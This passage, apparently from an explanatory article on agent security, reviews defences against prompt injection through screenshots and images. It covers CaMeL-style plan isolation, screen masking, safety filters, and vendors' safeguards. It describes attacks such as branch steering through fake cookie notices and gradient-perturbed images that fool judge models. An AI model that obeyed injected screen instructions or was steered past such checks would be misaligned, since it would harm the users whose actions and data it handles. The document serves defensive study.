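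The interpreter can also have faults. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports holes in CaMeL's data tracking and argues for a formally verified interpreter.

### When the untrusted data are images

CaMeL needs little change to handle a photograph attached to an email, because only the reading model, not the planning model, receives the pixels. An agent that operates a computer is harder to protect because its planner normally looks at the screen to decide where to click, and the screen mixes the software's own buttons with text and pictures from strangers.

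*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) kept the planner from seeing the screen. The planner writes a complete plan in advance, with branches for whatever might appear, and a vision-language model answers questions about the screen as the plan runs. These plans averaged 213 lines of code and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls on AgentDojo.

The researchers report that the design keeps up to 57% of the performance of a leading model. The figure comes from 109 OSWorld tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection. The protected agent completed 62 of them at least once in five attempts, but only 31, or 28%, in a single attempt. (The unprotected agent would probably have failed some of them on a second try too, so the true loss is somewhat smaller than this suggests.)

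CaMeL's policies also work less well when an agent acts through a screen. A command to send an email names its recipient, so software can check it, but a click at a given position might close a window or delete a file, depending on what is there. Foerster and colleagues therefore ran their agent without such policies.

That left it open to an attack the researchers call branch steering. Many plans include a step that closes a cookie notice if one appears. An advertiser can draw a fake notice inside a banner, so that the reading model reports its position and the agent clicks through to the advertiser's site. Altering the banner's pixels with a gradient attack had a similar result. A second model that checked the first one's answers didn't stop this attack, even when the researchers set the checker to raise many false alarms.

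CaMeL prevents an image from adding actions to the plan, but it can't ensure that the model reading the image interprets it correctly. This leaves open the attack for which computed images are best suited, since they are much better at causing misperception than at dictating commands.

### Hiding only part of the screen

Two later designs let the planner see the trustworthy parts of the screen. In one, Nikolić and colleagues put labelled boxes over reviews, comments and other outside material, including pictures. The agent can ask a separate model about a box, but the answer must be a number, a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a list. On ten purpose-built websites, agents completed about as many tasks as they did without the defence, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost, and no attack in a strengthened set of written injections succeeded.

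The protection depends on labelling every untrusted region correctly, because an attacker needs only one untrusted item to stay visible. Nikolić and colleagues mostly relied on labels that a site's owner would supply. When they had a model infer the labels from the structure of three popular sites, it missed between 0% and 8.5% of the groups of page elements. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, tested the same approach with other models and found that it left 37–44% of untrusted free text visible. They counted individual items rather than groups and defined "untrusted" more broadly, which may explain much of the difference.

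Seip and colleagues start with the whole screen covered and uncover only what their rules identify as belonging to the site or program. A missing rule therefore makes the system less useful but not less secure. In 160 hand-labelled screens, this method left no untrusted free text visible, but it also hid 62–77% of the trusted items.

They also argue that restricting the planner to short answers isn't enough, because a single yes or no can send a plan down the wrong branch. An attacker can also supply a value of the right type, such as an email address that differs from a colleague's by one letter. Their agent therefore uses a trusted source, such as the user's contact list, to determine the expected value before it looks at the one on the screen. Ordinary software then checks whether the two match. The user has to list trusted websites and contacts in advance, but doesn't have to approve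 each step.

These are the results with Qwen3.8-27B as the planner. The first two columns come from 65 tasks with injected instructions, and attack success counts a task if any of three runs was hijacked:

| Agent | Attack success (%) | Attacked tasks completed (%) | Ordinary OSWorld tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 46.2 | 95.4 | 58.3 |
| CaMeL on screenshots | 0 | 18.5 | 8.3 |
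| Partly covered screen | 0 | 86.2 | 30.6 |

The attacked tasks suit the method because most describe the needed value well enough for the agent to check it. The ordinary tasks are probably a better guide to how much usefulness is lost, although there were only 36 of them. Some require the agent to act on information it can't verify elsewhere. Seip and colleagues point out that an agent told to buy a laptop with a certain feature may find the feature mentioned only in the seller's description.

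The guarantee also doesn't prevent the agent from disclosing private information by mistake, and the researchers treat GitHub as a trusted reference for some checks although anyone can publish there. The attacks were written messages rather than computed images, but the planner wouldn't see a computed image either unless a rule uncovered it by mistake.

### Filters that ignore the image

An operator can also filter the model's answers. If the filter receives only the answer, altered pixels can't affect it directly. An attacker would have to make the main model write an answer that both helps with the crime and passes the filter, which takes more precise control than an ordinary jailbreak.

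Filtering only the model's answers suits dangerous instructions, which can be judged without seeing the request. A working procedure for growing a pathogen is dangerous whether the user asked for it in a sentence, a photograph or a drawing. A user could try to evade the filter by getting the answer in code or in fragments, but they could also do this with a text request.

A filter that ignores the image fails when the harm depends on what the answer refers to. "Yes, that's her" is harmless when the image is a holiday photograph, but dangerous when it is a picture a stalker took outside a house. Whether "Take two of these" is safe depends on which pills are in the photograph, and "the platform is open" can't be checked without the image. An email with a report attached looks the same to the filter whether it is going to a colleague or an impostor.

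More context would help the filter judge these cases, but every added input from an attacker is another way to fool it. A useful compromise for agents is to give the filter the user's typed request and the proposed action, but not the material the agent has read. Nikolić and colleagues describe such a check in Chrome, where a model isolated from web content vets each action. It could detect that a request to summarize a page has led to a payment. But if only the invoice gives the amount, it could not detect that the agent is paying €4,800 instead of €480.

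A service can also run a text-only filter alongside an image-reading filter and block an answer if either flags it. Suppose the text-only filter misses 10% of dangerous instructions and an attacker can fool the image-reading filter 80% of the time. At most 10% of the instructions get through, even if the image attack improves. Using both filters causes more false alarms, and the image-reading filter is still the only protection against harms that the text doesn't reveal.

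### Filters that see the image

In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested how easily an attacker can fool a model that judges images. They altered 750 unsafe images with a perturbation budget of 8 and asked open models to rate their safety from 0 to 100. With a short prompt, the alterations raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average rating from 27.9 to 83.3. With a detailed safety policy in the prompt, they raised it from 11.2 to 54.9.

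Some judges were poor filters even before the attack. LLaVA-1.5 scored the unaltered unsafe images at 78.1 with the short prompt, so the small rise to 80.3 doesn't show that it was robust. Models trained specifically for moderation were vulnerable too. One model's average score rose from 26.5 to 60.7 and another's from 34.8 to 61.7, although the attacker had an advantage because these models were built from the open ones used to compute the images.

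The evidence about commercial judges is much weaker. Wang and colleagues tested their images on GPT-5 only as a judge of picture quality, and the scores it gave rose by 0.02 to 0.70 points out of 100. They describe this as successful transfer, but a rise this small would rarely change a decision. However, they computed each image on a single model, while the transfer attacks that most often made commercial models misdescribe photographs used several vision encoders, so a stronger attack might raise the scores further. The quality scores also don't show how GPT-5 would perform as a safety filter.

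A filter that processes images could still catch many attacks, especially instructions written in the image. It would work better if built on a different vision encoder from the main model's, since an image that fools one copy of an encoder will probably fool another.

### What developers do now

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell agents that work from screenshots, and both warn that the screenshots may contain malicious instructions. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* acknowledges that instructions in an image may override the user's. OpenAI's *Computer use* tells developers to treat screenshots, web pages, PDFs and emails as untrusted and to count only the user's direct instructions as permission. OpenAI also offers browser tools that read a page's text, so developers can avoid screenshots for some tasks.

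In Anthropic's browser product, Claude takes screenshots of the pages it works on and uses them to decide what to do next, so the model that plans also receives untrusted images. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, the company relies on training Claude to refuse malicious instructions, on classifiers that scan incoming material, and on a check of each action before it runs. In the side panel's default mode, Claude approves lower-risk actions on its own and blocks or pauses the rest. Users can choose to review every action instead.

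Anthropic also limits which sites and applications Claude can use and what it can do there. Claude in Chrome can't open certain categories of site, asks before using financial ones and isn't allowed to trade stocks. A company's administrator can restrict it to a list of approved sites. On the desktop, where no sandbox separates Claude from the user's programs, Claude asks permission for each application, and Anthropic blocks some sensitive ones, such as trading platforms, by default. Developers who build their own computer-use agents also get classifiers that scan screenshots for possible injections. When the classifiers detect one, they prompt Claude to check whether the instruction came from the user. Developers can ask Anthropic to turn them off, for example when no person is present to answer.

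The automatic check in Claude in Chrome can see the latest screenshot. This gives it more context than Chrome's isolated checker, but it also means a hostile image can reach both the check and the model it supervises. Anthropic reports that attacks succeeded less than 0.08% of the time in its internal tests, which combine techniques already known to work. This is good evidence that the system resists familiar written injections, but weaker evidence that it would resist an image computed to fool both Claude and the check.
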